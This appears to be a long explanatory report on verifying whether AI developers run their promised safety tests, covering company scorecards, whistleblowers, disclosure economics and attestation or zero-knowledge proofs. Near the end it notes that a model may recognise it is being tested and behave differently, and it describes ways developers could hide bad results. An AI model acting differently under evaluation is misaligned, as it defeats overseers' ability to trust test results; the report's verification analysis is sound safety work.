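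Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each score. They agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments caused much of the disagreement. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had published evidence of red-teaming that covered every risk named in the commitments. All 16 companies had reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces.

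The paper acknowledges that these scores measure what companies publish. A company scores zero if the search finds too little evidence, but the companies had promised to publish information for only one of the eight commitments. For example, eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model), but a company may have good security and a good reason not to describe it. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. Only the lower figure can be right, because the other five companies each met at most two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 20.8%.

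A high score doesn't prove that a company ran the tests it promised. A company earns a point for a document that describes a practice, and nobody checks whether the practice took place. The commitment on marking AI-generated audio and images had the highest average score, 92%, partly because companies that make no such models met it automatically. For indicators about a particular model, the study covered only each company's flagship at the end of 2024, so a developer that tested its flagship but skipped the tests on its next model would have lost no points.

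The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index is broader and gives letter grades. No company got more than a C+, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). The evaluators found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had been "moving the goalposts" by weakening earlier commitments. In earlier editions, a panel of outside experts based the grades on public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Those answers can include facts that a company has not published, but they are still the company's own account of its conduct. Each grade also covers so many practices that a reader cannot tell from a C+ whether a company ran a particular test. The finding about weakened commitments is more useful here because anyone with both versions of a framework can check it. It also fits what Zhu found by comparing versions.

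*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores only the text of companies' promises. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on unmeasurable words such as "severe". The scores help readers judge whether a breach would be recognisable, but a company would get the same score whether it ran all its promised tests or none.

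These scorings therefore cannot provide a detection rate for skipped tests. Estimating q would require knowing which developers had skipped a test and counting how many of them the scoring had flagged. Wang and colleagues recommend a more modest improvement, that companies report what they did about each commitment, for example six months after making it. Outsiders could then spend less time searching and start by questioning the company's claims.

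### What insiders can add

Employees know things that a company's system cards and published scores don't show, such as how long a team had for a test and who told it to stop. In 2024 an OpenAI whistleblower told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before knowing whether the model was safe to launch. The newspaper reported that OpenAI had rushed through the internal testing in one week, as Transformer recounts.

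Insider accounts are often less specific than that. After working on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, David Robinson published an essay in The Atlantic calling the company's safety culture broken. He argued that OpenAI tends to fix problems only after they emerge. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken* reports no allegation from him that OpenAI skipped a particular test. His essay may help a regulator decide which company to look at, but the regulator would need the name of the test, the model version and the date to establish a breach.

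Robinson spoke after he had left, and current staff may stay silent for fear of retaliation. According to TensorFeed, SB 53 protects employees who raise concerns about compliance with a framework. These protections cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, and large developers must give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. A product engineer who hears that colleagues skipped a test may fall outside that group, although California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the authorities.

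The European Union's AI Act relies on the Union's general whistleblower directive, which also protects contractors and former staff. Laws like these help people who report a breach of a legal duty, but they may do little for someone who reveals that a company broke a voluntary promise, because there may be no legal violation to report.

A report also needs to reach someone who can act on it. When California's Attorney General served the subpoena, he asked anyone with information about the Hugging Face attack or similar incidents to contact his office. He appealed for information again when he sued, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An insider's tip can be valuable even when it proves nothing, because an investigator can learn from it which document to demand.

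### How likely is a report?

There is no good estimate of how often AI staff would report a skipped test, so these numbers are illustrative. Suppose 20 people know about it, each has a 2% chance of speaking within a year, and they decide independently. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one report is about 33%.

The result depends heavily on how many people know and how safe they feel. If each person's chance of reporting doubled to 4%, perhaps because of better legal protection, the chance of a report would rise to about 56%. The result also depends on the length of the release cycle, because q is the detection rate for one cycle. If a cycle lasts six months, the original 33% falls to about 18%.

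It is generous to assume that colleagues decide independently whether to report, because they share the same managers, lawyers and financial stakes in the company. Suppose that in half of all cases the pressure to stay silent is so strong that nobody would speak, and in the other half each person has a 4% chance of reporting within a year. The average chance per person is still 2%, but the chance of any report within a year drops from 33% to about 28%.

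In the running example, whose numbers are also illustrative, a developer gains 4 by skipping a test while the others run theirs. If insiders were the only means of detection, a cycle lasted a year and there were no false alarms, the developer would have to lose more than 12 after a report for the expected loss to exceed the gain. It earns only 10 in a whole cycle when everyone tests. With a six-month cycle, the loss would have to be about 22.

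False alarms would raise those figures. An employee may know that one team did not run a test but not that another team or a contractor did, and someone with a grievance may exaggerate. Asking for the test's name, the model version and a supporting document should filter out some mistaken reports, but it would also exclude a few true ones from people afraid to copy anything.

Research on corporate fraud suggests that a detection rate of about a third is not too pessimistic. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that in normal times only about one in three frauds at large American companies comes to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients had to find new auditors and came under unusual scrutiny, which exposed frauds that had started earlier. The paper compares these companies with others to estimate how much fraud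 usually stays hidden.

Their figure is the share of frauds that anyone detects, by any means, not the yearly chance that an insider reports one. Skipped safety tests may be harder to detect than fraud. Public companies must have their accounts audited, and investors who suspect fraud can profit by betting against the company. But few people outside an AI developer have either the access or a financial reason to look for a missing test.

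Money seems to affect whether employees speak up. An earlier paper by the same economists, *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), found that employees had exposed about 17% of the frauds in its sample. In health care, where American law can give whistleblowers a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was about 41%. SB 53 protects whistleblowers but offers them no reward, and AI staff who own shares in their employer could lose a great deal by speaking up. A reward might also attract more weak claims, so its effect on the gap between q and f is uncertain.

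### Which breaches these methods can catch

The two methods are good at different things, and what they can establish depends on which of the five breaches has taken place.

| Breach | What outsiders can learn from documents | What an insider could add |
|---|---|---|
| The developer never ran the test | That it published no result, or that it admits the omission | That nobody ran the test |
| It tested late or only in part | A missed deadline, if it publishes dates | How much the team left out, and on whose orders |
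| It tested a different model | A mismatch between version names, if it publishes them | Which version the team tested |
| It hid the result | That it published no result | That a result exists, and what it was |
| It changed the rule first | Both versions of the rule and the date of the change | Why the company changed it |

Public documents are enough to show that a developer changed a rule, if someone saved the old version. They can also show that a test was late or used the wrong version of the model if the developer publishes precise dates and identifiers, which a careful rule-breaker would avoid. They cannot show whether a developer skipped a test or ran it and hid the result.

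An insider can tell those two apart, but a company can make a report less likely by telling fewer people about the skipped test. In an illustrative calculation, the chance of a report within a year falls from 33% to about 10% if five people know instead of 20.

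## What can be inferred when a developer publishes no results

When a developer publishes no result for a promised test and no insider comes forward, the missing result is some evidence that the developer skipped the test. The strength of that evidence depends on how often developers that did run the test also publish nothing.

### Updating on a missing report

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, such as a missing test report. Suppose, for illustration, that developers skip a promised test in 100 of 1,000 model releases, and that a report is missing for 60% of the releases where they skipped the test and 15% of those where they ran it. (Developers that skipped the test but have a report might have published a result for an older version, for example.) Then 60 releases with a skipped test and 135 with a completed test have no report. A missing report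 therefore raises the probability that the developer skipped the test from 10% to 60/195, or about 31%. In the other 69% of cases with no report, the developer ran the test.

An observer who flagged every missing report would have a detection rate, q, of 60% and a false-alarm rate, f, of 15%. In the running example, skipping gains a developer an illustrative 4, so deterring it would require a loss after a flag of more than 4/(0.60 − 0.15), or about 8.9. Honest developers would then lose about 1.3 per cycle on average through false alarms.

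The 31% depends heavily on how often developers that ran the tests publish nothing. If developers had promised to publish every score on release day, those that ran the tests would have fewer innocent reasons for silence. If only 3% of them failed to publish, the chance that a silent developer had skipped the tests would be about 69%. OpenAI's framework does not clearly require it to publish its risk tiers, so their absence is weaker evidence of skipped tests than a broken promise to publish would be.

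Repeated silence is harder to interpret. Suppose some developers always skip tests and the rest never do. If two missing reports were independent evidence, they would raise the chance that a developer skips from 10% to 64%. But a developer that keeps all its results private will publish no report either time, whether or not it tested, so the second missing report may add almost nothing. A single decision about what system cards should contain could explain why all three of OpenAI's cards lacked the tiers.

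### The unravelling argument

Developers choose whether to publish, but these calculations assume that they stay silent at a fixed rate. An argument from economics implies that, under certain conditions, almost no one would choose silence. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller whose boxes each hold between 0 and 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but can stay silent or state a minimum, such as "at least six". A buyer who hears "at least six" should conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears nothing should conclude that the box is empty.

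The same reasoning applies to a safety test. Suppose every developer has a score from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), and all scores are equally likely.

1. If nobody publishes, the audience expects the average score, 0.5.
2. Every developer with a score above 0.5 then gains by publishing.
3. The audience realises that the developers still silent have scores between 0 and 0.5, and expects 0.25 from them.
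4. Developers with scores above 0.25 now publish, the expectation falls to 0.125, and so on.

In the end only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish, so the audience treats silence as the worst possible result. Milgrom (1981) proves a more general version in *Good News and Bad News*, for a salesperson who has several pieces of data and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. As long as the buyer responds sensibly to every report, the salesperson reveals everything that matters to the purchase.

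Grossman's result doesn't depend on reputation or competition, because his seller is a monopolist who will never meet the buyer again. If his model described AI developers, a law against false statements would be enough to get them to publish their results, without a rule requiring publication.

### Testing the premises on AI developers

The argument relies on six premises, and each is at least doubtful for AI developers.

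1. Every developer has a result, and the audience knows it. A developer that skipped the test has none.
2. The audience can check published results at no cost. Grossman's examples include the weight of a diamond, which anyone with a scale can confirm after the sale. Few customers could repeat a dangerous-capability test, or confirm which version of a model the developer tested.
3. The audience can detect omissions. Milgrom points out that his buyer must be able to verify the claim "I have reported everything I know." An AI developer could publish ten genuine scores and leave out an eleventh.
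4. Publishing costs nothing. A score is cheap to publish, but the tasks behind a biological test could help an attacker, and a score without its tasks is hard to check.
5. Everyone agrees on which results are good. A high score on a cyberattack test worries a regulator but may attract a company that sells security services. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) makes the case that non-disclosure can be the safest choice when a firm is unsure of its audience's preferences.
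6. The audience acts on its suspicion. Nobody pays full price for a box that is probably empty, but the victims of an AI-assisted attack may not be the developer's customers. A customer could suspect the worst about a model and still buy it.

The first premise is the most serious problem for anyone looking for skipped tests. The sixth gets less attention than it should. Even a sceptical public puts no pressure on a developer unless the developer loses sales, staff, investment or freedom from regulators as a result.

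Readers' limited attention also matters, since system cards can run to hundreds of pages. Milgrom considers a buyer who can absorb only some of a seller's results, say five out of forty. He assumes the results are independent and each is the same kind of evidence about quality. The seller then reports its five best results, and the buyer assumes the other 35 are no better than the worst of those five. If the seller reports only four, the buyer assumes the worst about every unreported result. Someone reading a summary of a system card could apply the same rule, but would first have to know how many tests were run.

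Grossman also proposes that sellers who cannot prove their claims offer a warranty against an event that everyone can observe, such as a car breaking down. Buyers can then treat a refusal to offer a full warranty as a sign of poor quality. An AI developer could similarly promise to compensate the victims of a specified harm. But Grossman assumes that the buyer's behaviour does not affect the chance of a breakdown, whereas much of the danger from AI comes from how people use it. A catastrophe could also cost more than any developer could pay, so even a reckless developer might offer such a warranty.

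### When silence may mean that no result exists

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which could move the share price without changing what the company will earn. His answer is that managers may have no information and cannot prove that they have none, so a manager with bad news can stay silent and pass for one with no news.

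In the safety-test example, let p be the chance that a developer has a result. Scores are again equally likely anywhere from 0 to 1, and each developer wants the audience to think its score is as high as possible. There will be a cut-off, t, above which developers publish and below which they stay silent. The silent group contains developers with no result, a share 1 − p of the total with an average of 0.5, and developers with results below t, a share pt with an average of t/2. A developer whose score is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent, so t has to equal the average for the whole silent group:

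t = [(1 − p)/2 + pt²/2] / [(1 − p) + pt]

Rearranging gives pt²/2 + (1 − p)t − (1 − p)/2 = 0. The table shows the solution for four illustrative values of p.

| Chance of having a result (p) | Cut-off (t) | Share of all developers hiding a result | Chance that a silent developer is hiding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 21% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 25% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 22% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 9% | 90% |

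Because scores are spread evenly, the cut-off is also the share of results that developers hide. At p = 0.5, they hide the worst 41% of results, and at p = 0.9, the worst 24%. Developers of the most dangerous models gain the most from staying silent. At p = 0.9, if a model scores 0.05 and its developer publishes nothing, the audience treats the model as if it had scored 0.24.

As p, the share of developers that have a result, rises from 50% to 90%, the share of all developers hiding a bad result stays at slightly over a fifth. More developers have a result, but each of them is less likely to hide it. The share hiding a bad result falls substantially only when nearly everyone tests. More testing does change what can be inferred from silence, because a silent developer has probably not tested when p is 50% but is probably hiding a bad result when p is 90%.

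This version of the model assumes that chance determines whether a developer has a result. But a developer may skip a test because it expects a bad score, in which case developers with no result would be worse than average. If their true average were 0.3 instead of 0.5, the cut-off at p = 0.5 would fall from 0.41 to about 0.26, because silence would look worse and more developers would publish as a result.

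### How sceptical real audiences are

In practice, disclosure is far from complete. Most restaurants do not post their hygiene grades unless the law requires it, even when they receive a scorecard to display. A restaurant could have many reasons for not posting its grade, so it is hard to tell whether customers are drawing the wrong conclusion when they see none.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News*, used a simple laboratory game to test how people interpret silence. A sender had private information and could reveal it to a receiver. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted receivers' behaviour accurately on average, and those who expected more credulous receivers withheld more.

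As an illustration, suppose every developer has a result, so the unravelling argument should work perfectly, but half the audience credulously treats silence as an average score of 0.5. If a developer cares equally about both halves, the cut-off score t, below which it stays silent, solves t = 0.25 + t/4, which gives one third. Developers would hide the worst third of their results even though everybody knew the results existed.

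The experiments did not involve AI, and regulators or rival companies may well be more suspicious than people in a laboratory game. But the finding about feedback is discouraging, because players in a repeated game can quickly learn what senders withheld, whereas major AI models come out a few times a year and the public may never learn why a result was missing. In an earlier version of the study, Jin and colleagues (2015) found that receivers drew better conclusions when they saw how often senders at each quality level had disclosed. A regulator with access to private results could help by publishing similar figures, such as the share of bad scores that developers had left out of their system cards.

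### A duty to disclose is not a duty to test

If a rule requires developers to publish results only for tests they have already run, they can comply by running fewer tests.

Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) describe a paradox in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*: "only if disclosure is mandatory will a seller not test and disclose". In their model, testing is free. If disclosure is voluntary, buyers assume that a silent seller tested its product and got a bad result, so the seller does better to test and publish. If sellers must disclose any test results, and buyers trust them to comply, buyers conclude that a silent seller did not test, and they treat its product as average instead of suspecting a bad result.

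In the safety-test example, a developer with a duty to disclose gets 0.5 if it does not test and an average of 0.5 if it does, so even a small cost of testing is a reason not to test. Without the duty, a developer can publish a good result and hide a bad one. Under Dye's assumptions, that option makes having a result worth (1 − t)²/2 on the same scale, which is about 0.17 at p = 0.5 and 0.29 at p = 0.9.

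*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses a more realistic model in which testing costs money and the cost differs between firms. Firms test less under mandatory disclosure because a result is worth less to them than under voluntary disclosure, though knowing their product's risk still helps them set a better price. Either rule can be better for society, since mandatory disclosure reveals bad results, while voluntary disclosure leads to more testing and so to more published good results.

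Their finding holds if firms are not liable for harm, or are liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take proper care. But under strict liability, a firm pays for any harm its product causes, however careful it was. Consumers who expect full compensation have no reason to care about the risk, so mandating disclosure makes no difference in the model.

Some of this literature supports disclosure rules. *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (Shavell, 1994) concludes that voluntary disclosure gives people too much reason to gather information, and that requiring sellers to disclose is desirable. Mere foreknowledge can improve one party's bargain without making the item more valuable, so society loses nothing if a seller stops paying for it. According to *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017), this result holds only if the seller and buyer are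 equally informed before the seller investigates. If the seller already knows more, mandatory disclosure no longer gives the best outcome.

AI developers know more than their customers before any formal test, because they have trained the model and watched it work. Dangerous-capability tests also protect people outside the sale, a benefit that an economic model of buyers and sellers leaves out. So there is little reason to think that AI developers would otherwise test too much, and less testing would probably be a real loss.

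Before setting out their model, Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate which information firms gather, it should also make firms disclose it, since they could no longer respond by testing less. That condition is the important one for AI rules. The four possible combinations of testing and disclosure duties have different effects on a developer that expects a bad result.

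| What the rules require | How the developer can avoid bad news | What its silence implies if it obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither testing nor disclosure | Skip the test, or run it and hide the result | It has no result or a bad one |
| Disclosure only | Skip the test | It did not test |
| Testing only | Run the test and hide the result | It has a bad result |
| Testing and disclosure | It cannot do so lawfully | Nothing, because silence is itself a breach |

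Under California's SB 53, a developer that fears a bad result can first remove the test from its framework, and would then have no result to disclose. A stronger rule would name the tests and require an entry for each one, including any the developer did not run.

Naming the tests is difficult because regulators have to know which ones matter. Polinsky and Shavell note that American manufacturers must test bicycle brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for anyone heavier. Leaving the choice to developers may be worse. *Test Design*, a paper on how sellers choose what to test, finds that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers decide, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

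Harsher penalties for hiding results may not lead developers to disclose more. Dye (2017), in *Optimal Disclosure When There are Penalties for Nondisclosure*, studies a seller who must pay damages to the buyer if someone later discovers that it withheld an estimate of the item's value. As the damages or the chance of getting caught rise, the seller discloses less often. A plausible reason is that a buyer who expects compensation will pay more for an item whose seller says nothing, in which case a fine paid to the state would not have the same effect. The seller can also escape liability by never acquiring the information. Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, find that the risk of a lawsuit for hiding bad news reduces the disclosure of good news. If developers with good results stop publishing them, the audience has less reason to be suspicious of silence.

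A duty to test, by contrast, makes silence more suspicious even when developers are allowed to keep their results private. If outsiders knew that a developer had run a test, p would be 1 and the cut-off would fall to 0, provided the other premises held. Proof that the test took place would therefore put pressure on the developer to publish the result, even if the proof did not reveal the score.

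## Proving that a test was run without revealing the model

A developer could prove that it ran a promised test without handing over the model, and even without revealing the score. The proof would be a record that is very hard to forge, and it would have to establish six separate claims:

1. This model: the developer tested the model it says it tested.
2. This test: it ran the promised test, with the promised tools and settings.
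3. This result: the test produced the score that the developer reports.
4. This date: the developer finished the test before its deadline.
5. Nothing omitted: the developer is not holding back the results of other runs.
6. Same model now in use: customers get the model that the developer tested.

Existing tools can prove fairly well which model was tested, on which test, when, and with what result. It is harder to prove that there were no other runs and that customers get the same model.

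### Hashes

A developer can publicly identify a model without revealing it by publishing its hash, a short string of characters computed from the file containing the model's weights. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, or to work backwards from a hash to the weights. If the developer later gives a regulator a different file, its hash won't match the published one.

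A hash alone does not hide a short secret. If a test score is a whole number from 0 to 100, anyone can hash all 101 possibilities and see which one matches. A developer that wants to commit to a score without revealing it yet should hash the score together with a long random string, then give the regulator both the score and the string later.

A hash identifies a file, but it is not evidence that anyone tested it. That requires either special hardware or a mathematical proof.

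### Enclaves and attestation

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. The processor encrypts the enclave's memory so that even the computer's owner should not be able to see or change what happens inside.

Attestation lets outsiders check what software an enclave is running. The hardware hashes the software loaded into the enclave and signs the hash with a secret key built into the chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes three checks an outsider then makes. The signature must trace back to the chip's manufacturer, the hash must match that of software the outsider trusts, and the signed report must contain a random number the outsider has just chosen, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

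The random number also helps to date a test. A report that contains the number must have been written after the outsider chose it. If the developer posts the report in a public log, it must also have been written before the log entry.

Bicakci stresses that attestation certifies only that the right model processed the right input in the right environment, not that the model made a good decision. Attestation of a safety test has the same limit, since an enclave will sign a test's result whether or not the test is any good.

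### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and the person checking it does not have to trust a chip. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works for an AI model. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, which works like the hash described above. It then runs the model on a prompt and publishes a proof that weights matching the commitment produce the stated answer. A proof can also hide the prompt and the answer, and show only that the answer meets some condition.

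*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) explains that a developer can prove it ran a test without revealing the model because any computation can be rewritten as a long series of additions and multiplications. The developer encodes all the steps in a polynomial, commits to it, and reveals its value at a few points that the developer could not predict. Two different polynomials of limited degree agree at relatively few points, so the checker will almost certainly catch an error anywhere in the computation without having to repeat the work.

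The main technical difficulty is rounding. AI models normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers at each step, and the result can vary slightly with the hardware and the order of operations. A proof needs exact values, so developers have to build a version of the model that uses only whole numbers and prove statements about that version.

### Attestable Audits, step by step

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) combines hashes, enclaves and attestation in a procedure for a developer and an auditor who do not trust each other. The developer wants to keep its weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret because a developer that knew them could prepare its model for the test.

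1. Prepare the model. Enclaves often have too little memory for a full model, so the developer may need a compressed version. An enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to both. The developer checks the attestation and encrypts its model so that only this enclave can open it. The enclave compresses the model, hashes the full and compressed versions, and publishes a signed statement that links the two hashes.
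2. Load the model and the test. A new enclave starts in the same way. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test software and questions. Neither sees the other's files.
3. Run the test. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, a walled-off area that stops the model and the test software from interfering with the enclave's own records. The test produces one overall result.
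4. Publish the result. The enclave signs a statement that contains the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the result, and publishes it in a public log.
5. Tie later answers to the tested model. To serve customers, the developer loads its model into another enclave, which compares the model's hash with the one in the log and shuts down if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement that links it to the model, the prompt and the test result.

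The last step would let customers check that the model they are using is the one the company tested. None of the nine companies studied by Abraham and Bucknall offered this. The fourth step could be changed so that the enclave publishes only a hash of the result combined with a random string. Outsiders would then know that the developer had a result, and the developer could not alter it before showing it to a regulator.

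### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran it in Amazon's Nitro enclaves on ordinary processors instead of the GPUs that usually run AI models. The model answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, on general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies. None of the benchmarks tests for a dangerous capability, but the same steps would apply to one that did.

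In the enclave, 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost $5.80, about 48 times the $0.12 they cost on a GPU. The paper's introduction and conclusion give a ratio of 21.7, but that appears to be the ratio for an ordinary processor without an enclave, which cost $2.61. Using the enclave raised that cost by another factor of 2.2.

Speed was a bigger problem than money. The enclave processed 1.84 tokens a second, while the GPU processed 202. At those speeds, a test that used 100 million tokens would take one GPU less than six days and one enclave about 630 days.

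Compression could also make a model look safer than it is, because it may lower the model's score on dangerous-capability tests. The compressed model in the enclave got 51.4% of the knowledge questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a GPU, although the two runs also differed in how much text the model could take in at once. A developer could test the compressed version and truthfully prove that it had passed, even if the full model would have failed. The signed statement from the first step would show that the compressed model came from the full one, but not that the two would get similar scores.

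### Confidential GPUs

Much of the prototype's overhead came from running without a GPU. Nvidia's H100 and later GPUs have a protected mode, often called confidential computing, that extends the enclave to the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expected this to reduce the overhead to about five times. That may have been too pessimistic, since the 2024 benchmark study *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPU* found that the protected mode slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect with larger models.

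Limited memory has been harder to overcome. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote, the protected mode did not work across several GPUs, so a model had to fit on one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and a model with 400 billion parameters needs about 200 even at 4 bits per weight. Nvidia has since introduced protection that spans several GPUs, but *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) still describes support across different kinds of AI chip as inconsistent.

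Companies already sell this kind of service. Bicakci describes one from Microsoft that runs a language model in an enclave and publishes a policy stating which versions of the model, software and standing instructions it has approved. A developer could build on the same technology to attest to its safety tests.

### Zero-knowledge proofs in 2026

In April 2026 Bicakci called zero-knowledge proofs "computationally prohibitive" for models with tens of billions of parameters, a fair description of most published systems. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that the zkLLM system took 388 seconds to prove a single run of a model with 7 billion parameters. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proofs for 16 tokens from versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model, took 104 to 526 seconds on ordinary processors.

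In November Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype it had tested on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), FlashProve proves about 110 tokens a second on one H100. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 20 seconds. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Anthropic's figures in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

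The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) can prove longer texts, up to 16,384 tokens. It took 92.5 seconds to prove 4,096 tokens from a model with 32 billion parameters. But its proofs are not zero-knowledge. Each one reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. An auditor might need far fewer, but Solberg recommends the current version only for models whose weights are already public.

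| System | Largest model in the tests | Tokens per second | Cost compared with ordinary use | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits prototype | 8 billion parameters | 1.84 | About 48 times | Yes, if the hardware is secure |
| FlashProve | 400 billion | About 110 | 72 to 94 times | Yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | About 44 | 41 to 50 times | No |

The cost ratios are only roughly comparable because each paper starts from a different baseline. They also make the proofs sound more expensive than they would be for a safety test. A company could not afford to multiply the cost of serving all its customers by 72, but it runs a test only a few times. Solberg puts the cost of a proof at 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens, or about $16 for a million. FlashProve could prove a million tokens, enough for a test with 1,000 short questions, in about two and a half hours on one GPU.

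Text length is a more serious limit. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time, or roughly 750 words. A test of cyberattack skills may have the model use tools over hundreds of steps, which can produce a far longer record. The proof also covers only the model's replies, not whether the simulated network behaved as described or whether the developer scored the replies correctly. An enclave, by contrast, can run the test software along with the model.

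FlashProve hides the weights, but anyone checking a proof needs to see the prompt and the reply. A developer could not publish those for a biological weapons test, so only an auditor with permission to read them could check the proofs. A proof that revealed only the score would avoid this, but it would have to cover the scoring as well as the model's replies.

### Matching the proof to the model in use

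FlashProve and Sable prove statements about a whole-number version of a model, while customers normally use the floating-point version. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that Anthropic compared 192 ordinary replies with FlashProve's whole-number model, and none matched that model's first choice of token at every position. A strict check would therefore have rejected all 192, even if the provider had served the right model. FlashProve also has a looser check that accepts some deviations but gives weaker assurance.

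The two versions may still get similar test scores. Solberg found that Sable's version of one model chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. Sable's versions of two other models scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics. These results are somewhat reassuring, but nobody has shown that scores would be as close on dangerous-capability tests. A developer could remove the doubt by serving customers the whole-number version, if it accepted a small loss of quality.

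A check that needs less computation may be enough if the only worry is that a developer tested one model and is selling another. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* proposes that the provider commit to the internal values the model computed while answering. The customer then picks a random path through the network and checks that the values along it fit the committed weights. Committing takes about 6 milliseconds and checking about 12. Allen and colleagues explain that this works when the provider actually ran a different model, because different models produce different internal values. The check does not yet protect against a provider that makes up the values.

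### Proving only a sample

A developer can commit to every answer in a test, then prove only those that an outsider picks at random. Jin, Zhang and colleagues use this approach to check whether a cloud company trained and ran a model as agreed. The company publishes hashes of the model's internal values as it works, and the customer later selects parts of the computation for an enclave to repeat. If the company falsified 10% of 1,000 parts, checking 10 parts at random would expose it with a probability of about 65%. Recording the hashes slowed the training of a 14-billion-parameter model by 11% to 28%.

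The order matters because a company that knew which parts the customer would check could falsify the others. The checks must also allow for rounding differences between machines. When the model answered prompts in a common low-precision number format, these differences were large enough for an attacker to hide changes in them, and only a more precise format gave reliable checks.

Suppose a developer reports 1,000 answers from a safety test and has made up 50 of them. If an outsider chooses 60 answers at random and the developer has to prove each one, the chance of catching at least one false answer is about 96%. At FlashProve's overhead of 72 times, the 60 proofs would take about 4.3 times as much computation as running the whole test, while proving all 1,000 answers would take 72 times as much. If the developer made up only five answers, the chance of catching at least one would fall to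 27%, and five answers could matter when a score is close to a danger threshold.

### What a valid proof leaves open

A developer can give a false impression using only valid proofs, because it chooses which runs to publish. Models generate text partly at random, so repeated runs of the same test give different scores. Suppose a model crosses a danger threshold in 80% of runs. A developer that runs the test once has a 20% chance of a reassuring result. If it runs the test five times and publishes only the lowest score, the chance is 67%, and with ten runs it is 89%. An enclave would sign the published result in each case, and the signature would not show that the other runs took place.

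A developer can also choose an easy test, or leave basic techniques out of a good one, as Anthropic once did. A hash would not reveal either problem, so someone has to read the test and judge it. Even in a good test, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently than it would in use. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

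The weights are also only part of what customers use. A developer can make a product more dangerous without changing the weights, by removing a filter or giving the model new tools, so the hash also has to cover the filters, tools and instructions. But every small update then produces a new hash, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which updates require a new test.

Attestation requires trusting the company that makes the hardware. If it leaked its signing keys or built in a weakness, someone could forge a signed result. Amazon, which makes the enclaves in Schnabl and colleagues' prototype, also develops AI models, so its rivals might not accept its signature. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several manufacturers, so that each party can rely on a manufacturer it trusts. This makes forgery harder, but it also increases the risk of leaking the model,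 because a flaw in any one enclave could expose it.

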